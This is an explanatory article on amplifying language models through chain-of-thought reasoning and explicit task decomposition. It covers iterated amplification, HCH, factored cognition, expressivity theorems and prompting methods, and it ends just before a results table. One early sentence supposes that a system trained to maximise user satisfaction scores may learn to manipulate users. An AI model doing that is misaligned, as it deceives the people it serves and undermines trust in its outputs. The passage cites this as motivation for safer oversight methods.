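# Chain-of-thought reasoning and explicit task decomposition as ways to amplify language models

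## Capability amplification and the two ways of adding reasoning

A large language model reads a text and continues it one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It can answer a question directly, but its answer is often better if it does more work first. Capability amplification is any procedure that uses more computation, or more calls to the model, to produce a better answer than the model gives in one direct attempt. The term comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who also wanted to use the better answers to train the model. If the amplified procedure is reliably better than the model inside it, its answers can serve as training data, and the model can learn to give them directly. This kind of training is called distillation.

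The model can do the extra work by reasoning at length in one running text, or a person, a program or the model itself can divide the task into subtasks for the model to solve one by one, often in separate calls. The difference matters because a model can use only what training has fixed in its weights and what is in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. The window holds the question, any documents that came with it, and whatever the model has written so far. Whoever designs the procedure therefore decides what text each call can use.

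A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes into its context window before the answer and can read as it continues. *AGISF Week 4*, the notes of a 2023 AI safety course in Paris, lists it as a form of amplification, which fits the definition above. The early theory of amplification, though, was almost entirely about dividing the work.

### The amplification loop

Training a system requires a way to tell good output from bad. The rules of Go determine who won, and a person can label a photograph. But nobody can grade a plan for a city's transit system with the same confidence, and waiting ten years to see how the buses run would make training very slow. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) worried about developers optimising a measurable proxy instead. For example, a system that maximises user satisfaction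 scores may learn to manipulate users. Their alternative, iterated amplification, builds a training signal for a large task from smaller tasks that people can handle.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which the human expert, H, answers a question with access to the model, M. One round goes as follows.

1. Draw a question Q.
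2. H writes a subquestion that would help with Q, and a copy of M answers it. H reads the answer and writes another subquestion. After a fixed number of these, H writes an answer A to the original question. This whole step is Amp(M).
3. Collect many pairs (Q, A) and train M to produce A when it reads Q alone.
4. Go back to the first step with the newly trained M as the helper.

At the start M answers at random, so its help is useless and Amp(M) is just H. M then learns from H's answers to handle the questions that H can answer alone. H can now use M's help with those questions to answer slightly harder ones, M learns those answers too, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues required only a small improvement from each round. If ten copies of M working together do 10% better than one copy alone, M can still learn from the result, even if the collaboration is very inefficient.

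H would have to answer a great many questions, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict H's moves (which subquestion to ask next and how to combine the replies) and used it in place of H to generate most of the data. They expected this second model to need far fewer examples, since it learns only to divide questions and combine answers. They also allowed for a version of the third step in which Amp(M) supplies a reward and M learns by reinforcement to score well on it, and they suspected that many important applications would need this version. They tested the imitation version on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of H.

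The loop has the same structure as the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, where a slow search through possible moves improves on the network's first guess and the network then learns to predict the search's result. But iterated amplification lacks the external standard that Go has in who wins the game, so a good answer is defined only by how H divides questions and weighs the replies.

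This relies heavily on H. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains the two assumptions with the example of guarding a computer network. A person who cannot do the whole job must still be able to split it into parts, such as attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The person must also be able to do the smallest pieces, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

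The trained model, M, does not have to decompose the task. Distillation keeps the answers and discards the subquestions, so M may solve the task in a quite different way. Christiano and colleagues thought this flexibility important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently "can be much less efficient than considering the problem holistically". They needed decomposition to generate the training signal, but did not claim that it was the best way to solve problems.

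### The tree of people at the limit

Suppose H always asks two subquestions and training is perfect. The first trained model then answers as one person would. The second answers as a person with two such helpers would, making a team of three. The third answers as a team of seven, and the nth as a team of 2ⁿ − 1. After ten rounds, the model answers as a team of 1,023 people would, although answering a question in any round took only one person and two calls to a model.

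Repeating this process without end produces HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". It is an idealised tree in which a person answers a question with the help of copies, who can consult further copies. Hubinger notes that the loop reaches HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so no actual training run will get there. The idealisation is still useful because it turns two vague questions about the trained model, whether it would be safe and whether it would be capable enough, into questions about a tree of people. Hubinger hopes the model would be safe, since people direct everything the tree does and we have some control over what those people do, though he grants that they might carry out a bad policy by accident or on purpose. Whether the model would be capable enough depends on whether a person of the kind who supplies the training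 data can always break a task that is too hard into easier ones. If some problems can be solved only by a flash of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce, the scheme fails on those problems.

### Factored cognition, and why each call should see little

The hypothesis that such a tree could do serious thinking is called factored cognition. It holds that people or models can break sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks", in the words of Ought's *Factored Cognition*. Ought is a non-profit that set out to test the idea, at first with people in place of models.

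Ought's design, presented in May 2018, gave each participant a workspace containing one question. The participant could write notes, ask subquestions, or reply. Each subquestion went to someone else in a new workspace, who saw only the subquestion and not the larger problem. Each person worked only briefly, for a suggested maximum of 15 minutes. Participants could pass pointers to documents too long to fit in a subquestion, such as novels, and the next person could open them piece by piece.

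One reason to work this way is to gain capability, since a task may involve more material than any one expert can read. Christiano and colleagues hoped that H could divide a question about a hundred-page design document without reading all of it, passing down pieces that depend on less and less of the text until only isolated facts remain.

The more distinctive reasons concern oversight. If each step is small and the system records what information was available at that step, someone can check it without reconstructing the whole train of thought. Ought calls this process-based supervision, in contrast to outcome-based supervision, which is based only on the final result. A bad outcome would have to result from a series of steps that people had individually endorsed. Ought described this as far from a guarantee, but a better starting point than a system trained only on results. Isolation also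 prevents hidden state from building up over time, since whoever answers a subquestion starts fresh and stops within minutes. Short messages between workspaces leave less room for a certain class of security problem, though they also carry less information.

Ought treated the hypothesis as open. The framework can run any algorithm, because people can follow the steps of a program in it, but nobody knew whether participants who each see only a fragment could come up with the right program. Arithmetic is an easy case, while a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook is hard, because a normal reader would have spent weeks building up the concepts and habits it requires, and participants don't have that time.

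### One sum, three procedures

Once language models could follow instructions, researchers could try the same idea with prompts. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared three procedures that people often group together as step-by-step reasoning. The calculation ((7×8)+(12×5))−(9×4) = 80 illustrates how they differ.

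In a plain chain of thought, a single model call reads the whole expression and writes something like "7 times 8 is 56, 12 times 5 is 60, together 116; 9 times 4 is 36; 116 minus 36 is 80". The model chooses the steps itself, and at every token it has the original expression and all its earlier working in its context window.

The second procedure asks the model to name its subtasks, but still uses one context. The prompt contains the same expression and an instruction to proceed by subquestions. The model writes "What is 7×8?", answers "56", writes "What is 12×5?", answers "60", and continues through 56+60, 9×4 and 116−36 until it writes a marker that it has finished. The working now has a fixed format, but the model still answers each subquestion with access to the rest of the context, including the original expression. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call this chain-of-thought decomposition.

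Their third procedure, factored decomposition, hides context. One call, the orchestrator, divides the work and keeps track of it. Other calls, the subagents, each answer a single subquestion in a fresh window. With the sum above, and leaving aside the standing instructions and examples in each prompt, the calls run like this:

| Call | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Orchestrator | The whole expression | Q1: 7×8? Q2: 12×5? Q3: 9×4? Q4: answer 1 plus answer 2? Q5: answer 4 minus answer 3? |
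| 2. Subagent | "What is 7×8?" | 56 |
| 3. Subagent | "What is 12×5?" | 60 |
| 4. Subagent | "What is 9×4?" | 36 |
| 5. Orchestrator | The expression, its list, three answers | Q4: 56+60? Q5: answer 4 minus 36? |
| 6. Subagent | "What is 56+60?" | 116 |
| 7. Orchestrator | All of the above and the fourth answer | Q5: 116−36? |
| 8. Subagent | "What is 116−36?" | 80 |
| 9. Orchestrator | All of the above and the fifth answer | A marker that no subquestions remain |
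| 10. Final call | The expression and the five question-and-answer pairs | 80 |

Ten calls are excessive for a sum that one call can do, but splitting up the work helps when something in the question could mislead the model. Suppose the user adds "I think the answer is 84". In the first two procedures, that remark is in the context window during every step of the working and may bias it. The subagent that answers "What is 9×4?" doesn't receive the remark. This protection is incomplete, because the orchestrator and the final call both read the original question, and the final call can still disregard the working. Each subagent's answer is also easy to check, because anyone can ask the same short question again.

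The same isolation stops a subagent from catching a mistake in the plan. If the orchestrator misreads a bracket and assigns the subtask 56−60, the subagent will correctly return −4.

### What hidden context can cost

In the sum, all but the last two subquestions can be read directly from the problem, and those two need only a number from earlier. For many other questions, the subquestions can't all be listed at the outset because later ones depend on the answers to earlier ones. Suppose someone asks how an intruder got into the computer network. The sensible first step is to find which machine behaved oddly first. If it was the print server, at 2:14 in the morning, the next step is to find out who had logged in to it before then. If the answer is a maintenance account, the next question is where else that account had been active.

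Task decomposition allows for steps that must be done in order. Some tasks are inherently serial, as *AGISF Week 4* objects, but Christiano and colleagues had already pointed out that the copies of M need not run in parallel. An orchestrator can wait for each answer before it writes the next subquestion, though this takes longer.

The more serious loss is what a subagent read and did not report. While searching the logs for the first odd event, it may have read a line showing that somebody had reset the maintenance password the day before. The subquestion was about odd machines, so the reply was "the print server, at 2:14", and the password line was lost with the subagent's context. A model reading the logs in a single context would still have had that line available when the maintenance account came up. The orchestrator could ask for fuller reports or send another subagent back to the logs,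 but it would first need some reason to think there was something to find.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw a cruder version of the problem. Their model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense outside the original context, got no useful answer, and then asked them again without fixing them. They also measured accuracy on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets, using a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. With worked examples in the prompt but no reasoning, the model got 79.7% right. Chain of thought raised this to 86.0%. Naming subquestions and answering them in one context gave 85.6%, while answering them in separate contexts gave 81.8%, which keeps about a third of the gain. Naming subquestions therefore barely lowered accuracy in this experiment, and most of the loss appeared when the model answered them in separate contexts.

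These results come from one 2023 model with no special training in decomposition, and the three procedures were not held to the same token budget, so we can't tell which gets more out of the same model for the same amount of computation. Even if a procedure produces a better answer, a model may not be able to learn to give that answer directly. Ought expected some domains to resist efficient distillation almost regardless of the method. The procedures also need to be compared on how easily their reasoning can be checked, which was a main reason for using small contexts. A long chain of thought may be a poor record of how the model reached its answer, even if it is right more often. In a tree of short answers, each step may be easy to inspect, but the overall answer may still be wrong because the questions were badly chosen.

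## How reasoning in a single context adds capability

In the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the model answered more questions correctly when it wrote out its working first, even though it drew only on the question and its own weights. Researchers have offered two main explanations for the improvement. Writing may let the model carry out more steps in sequence than it otherwise could, or it may replace one hard prediction with several easier ones. Both can be true, but they imply different effects as the chain gets longer.

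### Fixed depth, and what a written token changes

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position collect information from the positions before it, and a small network then processes that information. After the last layer, the model outputs one token. One run through the layers is called a forward pass.

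Within a pass, each layer can use results only from the layers below it. If we count each layer as one round of work, a model with 40 layers does 40 rounds in sequence before it outputs a token. A longer question adds positions for the model to process in parallel, but it doesn't add rounds.

Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit. When the model writes "56" for 7×8, that token goes into the first layer on the next pass, so all 40 layers are available to work on it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. After writing T tokens, the model may have done on the order of T steps in sequence, which the number of layers would otherwise have capped.

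This account also helps explain a result from 2022. Wei and colleagues, whose paper made chain-of-thought prompting popular, had a model write a row of dots as long as the working would have been. The model did no better than when it answered directly. The dots gave it more passes, but they were the same whatever it had computed, so they carried no results from one pass to the next.

Li and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers from scratch on a problem like tracking one of five cups in a row through a long list of shuffles. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five places. When the models learned to write the arrangement after every shuffle, they solved the task.

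To test whether the chains helped simply by giving those models more to learn from, Li and colleagues also trained a version that had to predict the same intermediate arrangements but never got them back as input. On the cups, this version still did far worse than the models that used the chain, especially with few layers. It did much better at adding a list of numbers modulo 7, at least for lists of moderate length. Order doesn't matter in a sum, so a model can count how often each number occurs and compute the result from those counts, without adding the numbers one by one. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for shuffles of five objects.

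### What the proofs establish

How much capability a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the input length, n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out the main cases in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

| Intermediate tokens | What some transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of very shallow parallel circuits. These exclude following an arbitrary finite-state machine and deciding whether a path connects two points in a directed network. |
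| About log n | Perhaps slightly more, though Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which it helps |
| Proportional to n | Any finite-state machine, which covers the cups |
| Proportional to n² | Whether a path connects two points in a directed network |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

The exclusions in the first row rest on conjectures that most complexity theorists accept and nobody has proved.

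Behind the table is one chain of inclusions. Write TIME(t) for the problems that a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) for those that a transformer can solve with about t intermediate tokens. Then, leaving out logarithmic factors on the right,

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

In the proof of the left side, the transformer imitates the Turing machine, generating one token per step. A Turing machine moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up all the earlier moves to get the current position on the tape, then finds the symbol there by looking back for the last token that recorded a write at that position. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, presents this as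 the basic idea behind the proofs in the area. The square on the right arises because every new token attends to all the earlier ones, and a Turing machine that imitates the transformer has to compute each of those look-ups.

Li and colleagues instead used the chain to simulate a circuit, with one token for each of its T logic gates. If the input is two bits and the circuit computes "second bit AND NOT first bit", the third token is the negation of the first, and the fourth is the AND of the second and third. Without any chain, their model can't even tell whether a long enough string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A chain of only about log n tokens, where n is the input length, doesn't extend what the model can compute, because there are so few possible chains of that length that a shallow circuit could try all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one.

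Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that there is no length beyond which more tokens stop adding power. For any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n tokens, and any ε > 0, some problems can be solved with r(n)^(1+ε) tokens but not with r(n). The inclusions above, on their own, give only a coarse version of this result, in which the longer chain's length must be about the ninth power of the shorter one's. Le and colleagues sharpened it by padding inputs with blank symbols. If a slightly longer chain solved no additional problems, the padding argument would extend this to longer and longer chains, until it contradicted the coarse version.

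These theorems idealise the transformer in important ways. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use attention that spreads evenly over some tokens and ignores the rest, numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text, and a slightly generalised form of the usual normalisation step. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed, which is closer to real hardware, but they allow a different model for every input length and store the circuit's description in the numbers that encode each token's position. A polynomial number of steps can also be enormous. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of n³ tokens would be a billion tokens long, and Merrill and Sabharwal call a polynomial number of passes through a large model likely intractable in practice.

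### Whether training finds these solutions

The larger omission is that a theorem of this kind doesn't address training. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, would find them. Even in the cup experiment, Li and colleagues wrote the chains by hand and trained the models on them, so the models never had to learn to track the arrangement without being shown how.

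Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, closed part of this gap for a very small case. They proved that gradient descent finds weights that let a one-layer transformer follow a variable step by step through a list of clauses such as a = −1, b = +a, c = −b. They also proved this for a version with shuffles like those of the cups. They say theirs was the first such guarantee for problems that a transformer of fixed depth presumably can't solve without a chain.

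In the same study, whether the model could solve longer problems than it saw in training depended on the algebra of the task. If exactly one action leads from any state to any other, the learned procedure works on much longer problems. With shuffles, it works only up to a fixed multiple of the training length. Many different shuffles move a cup from place 2 to place 4, so the attention layer has more distractors and focuses less sharply on the clause it needs. Training the model repeatedly on its own longer chains removed this limit in this setting, and the solvable length doubled each round.

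That result is encouraging for amplification, but the task is tiny and the training data explicitly included the right kind of step. No comparable result exists for a large model that must work out on its own which steps a legal argument or a software bug requires.

### A sequence of easier predictions

Serial depth can't be the whole explanation. A typical school word problem takes only a few steps, and a model with dozens of layers might have enough depth to do them in one pass. Learning to do this from examples may still be very hard.

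*On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs* (Kang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes this point by counting table entries. Take a sum with the same shape as the one in the previous section, ((a×b)+(c×d))−(e×f), let each letter be a single digit, and keep only the last digit of every result. A model that memorised the answers would need a table with 10⁶ entries, one for each combination of digits. A model that works step by step needs three tables of 100 entries each, for multiplication, addition and subtraction, plus some rule for choosing what to do next. These add up to about 300 entries, and a smaller table takes fewer examples to learn.

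A neural network isn't a lookup table, so Kang and colleagues tested whether real models behave as if the count mattered. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. Of 50 problems picked at random, 49 could be solved in a chain of steps that each use an equation with only one unknown left. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on the training set. A thousand examples with written reasoning gave much better results than seven thousand with only the answer. As they point out, each worked example contains far more information than a bare answer, so comparing the number of examples overstates the benefit of written reasoning. But the model trained only on answers improved so little that they concluded it couldn't learn to break the problems up internally without explicit training.

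Kang and colleagues found that decomposition helped in all six tasks they studied, which ranged from multi-step questions about a set of documents to air travel planning. But a single chain wasn't always enough. In the Game of 24, a player must use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Each operation is trivial, but it is hard to tell which to do first, and a model that follows only one line of working usually picks a bad one. A search that tried several branches did much better.

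*Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable* (Yang, Li and Wipf, 2025) gives a more formal version of the argument. It studies a model that learns a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. If the examples show the intermediate steps, learning the whole task is only as hard as learning its hardest step. Splitting a task into twenty steps therefore helps little if one of them is nearly as hard as the original task.

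Their example of an otherwise unlearnable task is sparse parity. The model is given strings of bits and must determine whether the number of ones in a few particular positions is odd, without being told which positions count. The learning procedure they analyse fails without intermediate steps, however many examples it gets, but succeeds with suitable ones. A different procedure might learn the task without them. In experiments with language models, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern on arithmetic and logic tasks. Accuracy rose as the hardest step got easier, almost regardless of how complex the whole task was, and on some Boolean functions it went from near chance to near perfect.

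### When more steps stop helping

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, argue that steps can be too small, even if smaller steps are easier to learn, because every additional step is another opportunity for error.

They treat answering a question as choosing one of m options after training on D examples, where the inputs vary in d independent directions. More options hurt in two ways. Each option gets only D/m examples, so a new input lies further from the nearest example with the right answer, by a factor of m^(1/d). The options also sit closer together, so the model's output has to change more abruptly between them, which costs another factor of m^(1/d). Together these give an error that scales as

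m^(2/d) · D^(−1/d).

Suppose a task has N possible answers. A model can choose among all N directly, or it can follow a chain of thought down a tree with m₁ options at the first step, m₂ at the second and so on, where the numbers of options multiply to N. The errors of the steps add, and a step with m options contributes a term m^(2/d). Reasoning therefore has a lower error than answering directly when the sum of these terms is smaller than their product, N^(2/d). For a given number of steps, the best tree has the same number of options at every level.

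As a made-up example of the effect, suppose that d is 2, which makes the error at each step proportional to the number of options, and that there are 6,561 possible answers.

| Steps | Options per step | Total error, in arbitrary units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,561 | 6,561 |
| 2 | 81 | 162 |
| 4 | 9 | 36 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 16 | 1.73 | 27.7 |
| 32 | 1.32 | 42.1 |

The figure of 1.73 options per step describes a chain with redundancy, in which several paths lead to the same answer, so each step narrows the possibilities less than a choice between two options would. The best number of options per step is e^(d/2), or about 2.7 here, and the best number of steps is (2/d) ln N, or about nine. If a task already has fewer than e^(d/2) options per step, lengthening the chain makes things worse.

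This is consistent with the theorem by Le and colleagues that longer chains always add power. The theorem assumes perfect weights and compares what is possible across all problems, while Nadgir and colleagues hold the problem fixed and ask how often a model with imperfectly learned steps gets it wrong. A longer chain can therefore let a model solve new problems while lowering its accuracy on those it could already solve.

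In tests of the formula on real models, Nadgir and colleagues confirmed the power law for image classification, provided the groups of images were meaningful and not random. They confirmed the threshold for small transformers on artificial trees. They also found that Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, predicted each next token in a written GSM8K solution with much more certainty than it predicted the answer when it had to answer immediately, as expected if the steps are easier choices.

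The evidence for a best reasoning length in ordinary use is weaker. The paper used different instructions to make two older models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, reason for shorter or longer, and errors were lowest at intermediate lengths. It also split problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, into groups chosen to give the clearest signal, but the hardest group still showed no clear best length. The paper acknowledges that these results are not conclusive. The derivation also works with upper bounds on error, and it assumes that the model can tell which next steps are plausible and only has to pick the right one. That assumption is reasonable for algebra, but much less so for an essay or a research plan.

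### From the prompt to the trained model

In 2022, researchers got these gains by changing only the prompt. Wei and colleagues put a few worked solutions before the question. Kojima and colleagues left out the solutions and added "let's think step by step", which also worked. Li and colleagues recount that prompts helped even when the worked examples contained wrong reasoning. This is easier to explain if the examples helped mainly by getting the model to write something before answering, rather than by teaching it how to solve the problem.

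Chain-of-thought reasoning helps with a narrower range of tasks than early enthusiasts expected. *To CoT or not to CoT?* combined the results of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, answering directly was almost as accurate as reasoning first, unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. This is roughly what one would expect from both explanations. For example, a question about the capital of Mongolia has no intermediate results to carry forward and doesn't obviously divide into easier questions.

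Developers then began to train models to reason without a special prompt. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 typically write long chains of thought before they answer, often as a result of reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on longer chains. Because such models already reason step by step, the gains of 2022 are a poor guide to what the prompt "think step by step" adds today. How much a model reasons, and whether that amount suits the problem, now matters more.

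### Several tasks in one context

It doesn't always decide well. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (preprint, October 2026), Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues tested what happens when one prompt contains several unrelated tasks. For each model, they picked tasks it had solved alone in three out of three attempts, put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of them into one prompt, and asked for all the answers in order. They measured single-task accuracy in fresh runs so that lucky successes in the selection round wouldn't exaggerate the drop from combining tasks.

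Accuracy fell on all but the two datasets that need hardly any reasoning. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, lost about 7 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when it got ten questions together. Smaller open models lost more. Most responses used less than a quarter of the context window, so lack of space wasn't the cause.

The models had reasoned less about each task when the prompt contained more of them. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues tagged each task to count the thinking tokens the open models spent on it. With k tasks in the prompt, a model spent roughly k^(−0.54) times as many tokens on each task as it did on the same task alone. That exponent is the median over models and datasets, and individual values ranged from −0.88 to −0.04. At the median, each of ten tasks gets about 29% of its usual tokens, and each of twenty gets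 about 20%. The total still grows, but ten tasks together get only about three times as many tokens as one.

Long and short tasks lost about the same share of their tokens. A model can answer an easy question with 70% fewer tokens if it would normally think for far longer than necessary, but it often can't do this on hard questions, which is where the models failed. Each model tended to fail on the same tasks whatever the batch size (correlation 0.81), while different models mostly failed on different tasks (0.24).

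Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues call this an implicit thinking budget. The name fits the pattern, but they say they don't know what causes it. They counted reasoning tokens only for open models, so for Claude Opus 5 they showed the drop in accuracy but not the power law. The tasks in each prompt came from the same dataset and were independent, whereas the parts of a real project depend on each other. Training seems to make some difference. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published intermediate training stages, reinforcement learning left the shrinkage about the same but reduced the accuracy lost to it.

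The pattern is useful to anyone who knows which tasks are fragile. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues put robust tasks into large batches and gave fragile ones small batches or their own prompts. This saved 43% of tokens on average without lowering accuracy, though the average excludes the AIME problems, nearly all of which needed their own prompts. For Claude Opus 5 on GPQA-Diamond, it saved 24% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. These figures assume that someone has already measured how batching affects accuracy on each task. When a simple predictor guessed this from the question text instead, Opus 5 used almost as many tokens as without batching, and its accuracy fell by 2 points.

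This weakens the case for keeping a large job in one context, where the model can see everything, because the model may give each part less thought than it would give that part alone. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues suggest that agents hand the steps that need the most reasoning to subagents with a fresh context. They didn't test this, and it would bring back the problems of hidden context.

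## How explicit decomposition works

If the model needs a fresh context to give a step enough thought, something has to choose the steps, decide what text to include with each one, and combine the results. In explicit decomposition, these are separate jobs, each often done by a separate call to the model.

### The parts of the program

A program that answers questions recursively can be short. Ought calls a program that describes how to break down a task a recipe.

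```
answer(question, text, levels):
    if levels == 0 or simple_enough(question, text):     # stopping rule
        return solve(question, text)                     # solver
    results = []
    repeat at most k times:
        sub = next_subquestion(question, text, results)  # decomposer
        if sub == "done": stop repeating
        passed = select(sub, text, results)              # router
        results.add(sub, answer(sub, passed, levels - 1))
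    return combine(question, results)                    # aggregator
```

The function calls itself, so it can split a subquestion the same way it splits the original question. The limits `levels` and k keep it from running forever. With three subquestions at each of four levels, it makes up to 3⁴ = 81 solver calls, plus the calls that split, select and combine. In HCH, a person does all of these jobs at every point of the tree, and `levels` has no limit. Recursive language models, a newer method for handling very long inputs, have much the same structure.

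The decomposer may write a plan that the program can't read. In *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues asked several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to write their plans in a fixed format. The models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters often broke the format. Versions of those two models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 did much better, but at 14 billion parameters, the version trained this way broke the format more often than the ordinary one.

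Even if the plan is sound, the router may send the solver the wrong text. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that had to identify the placebo used in a vitamin C trial. It picked a paragraph that compared results for "the vitamin C group and the placebo group". Another paragraph explained that the placebo was dextrose in water, but the solver never received it.

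Even with the right text, a solver can give an answer that is true but of little use. When the same researchers asked how well patients had kept to a treatment, the model replied that compliance was good in both groups. The paper also gave the average daily intake, about 400 kcal, which was the detail a reviewer would want.

Combining answers caused most of the errors in one task from *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022). The model had to join the last letters of the words in a list, one word at a time. It rarely picked a wrong letter, but it sometimes dropped one when joining them. For example, when it had "dte" from the first three words and "w" from the fourth, it answered "dte" instead of "dtew".

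The stopping rule has to reflect what the solver can do. To reverse a list, the program in *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) kept halving it until three items were left, because the model was reliable at that length. Few tasks have such a clear threshold. In *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems*, Sypherd (2024) reviewed research showing that language models were bad at recognising whether they could do a task, so a system often had to try a step to find out. Sypherd also warns against assuming that smaller steps are always better, citing work in which putting several tasks into one prompt raised accuracy on all of them. The 2026 batching tests mostly found a loss, so the effect seems to depend on the tasks and the model. At the other extreme, some schemes give every step its own call and take a vote among several attempts.

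### When each method splits the task, and what it hides

Researchers used prompts to build several versions of this program, many of them in 2022. The versions differ in when they choose the subtasks and in what input the model receives in each call to solve a subtask.

Press and colleagues proposed self-ask after they noticed that GPT-3 could often answer both halves of a question but not the whole. They called this the compositionality gap. For example, a model may know who wrote a book and when that writer was born, but still give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born. GPT-3 missed about 40% of the questions whose parts it had all answered correctly, and *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that larger versions did no better on this measure. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) also found the gap in newer models, including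 Meta's Llama 3, when they had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

In self-ask, the model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and repeats this until it can answer the original question. It does this in one continuous text, so it can use everything it has written. A search engine can instead answer each follow-up question, receiving only that question. According to the survey, self-ask outperforms a plain chain of thought by a few percentage points on three sets of questions designed to require several facts.

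Zhou and colleagues' least-to-most prompting fixes the whole list of subproblems at the start, from easiest to hardest. Each later call receives its own subproblem together with the earlier ones and their answers. For example, to join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", the model first gets "ke" from the first two words and then adds "g". On lists longer than those in the prompt's examples, least-to-most prompting worked much better than a chain of thought. With twelve words, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 got 74.0% right, against 31.8% with a chain of thought, or 38.4% when the chain-of-thought prompt contained eight examples instead of two.

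The difference was even larger on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions. Least-to-most prompting got 99.7% right and chain of thought got 16.2%. But the least-to-most prompts included eight worked examples of how to split a command, which the chain-of-thought prompt lacked, so people had shown the model a large part of the plan.

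In decomposed prompting, from Khot and colleagues, a decomposer writes one subquestion at a time, choosing each after the previous one has been answered. To join the first letters of "Jack Ryan", it writes subquestions to get the words in the name, then the first letter of each, then the letters joined by a space. When it has "J R", it writes a marker that ends the run. An ordinary program sends each subquestion to a handler, which may be a prompt with its own examples, another decomposer, a calculator or a search index. The decomposer keeps the full history, but the handler receives only its subquestion.

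Plan-and-execute methods prompt the model for a complete plan and then make one call per step. In one variant, the plan is a directed graph of subtasks with each one's dependencies listed, so that independent subtasks can run at the same time. The table describes both as Liu and colleagues implemented them.

| Method | When it chooses subtasks | What a solving call reads |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ask | One at a time | Everything written so far |
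| Least-to-most | All at the start | Its subproblem, the earlier ones and their answers |
| Decomposed prompting | One at a time | Its subquestion and the handler's own examples |
| Plan-and-execute | All at the start | The original question, earlier results, its step |
| Graph of subtasks | All at the start, with dependencies | The original question, earlier results, its subtask and dependencies |

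Methods that choose every subtask at the start work better for the sum than for the break-in, where nobody could have known in advance that the maintenance account would matter. Sypherd notes that more advanced systems start with a plan and revise it as they complete each step.

Of the five methods, only decomposed prompting comes close to the isolation Ought wanted. In plan-and-execute, every call still includes the original question, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can work from fragments of a task.

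Khot and colleagues tested isolation more directly. They wrote out the steps of their letter-joining program (list the words, number the letters, pick the one at the right position, join them) as a single chain of thought. Separate calls still did better, at least with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. Khot and colleagues attribute this to how the steps are taught, since each handler's prompt can hold many examples of one small skill. Radhakrishnan and colleagues later found that separate contexts lowered accuracy. The tasks may explain the disagreement. Finding the fourth letter of "Herbert" requires only the word itself, while a subquestion taken from a longer problem often depends on the rest of it.

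Some of the reported gains have little to do with reasoning. Khot and colleagues added a handler that fixed common formatting errors in chain-of-thought answers, and accuracy on two sets of maths problems rose by 14 to 17 points.

### Which tasks repay the cost

Liu and colleagues compared several methods on one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024. Besides the two planning methods, they tested ReAct, in which the model alternates between a thought, a subtask and its result, so it can use each result to choose the next subtask. ReAct usually includes tools such as a search engine, but here the model had none. Each cell shows the score out of 100, followed by a slash and the average number of tokens per question.

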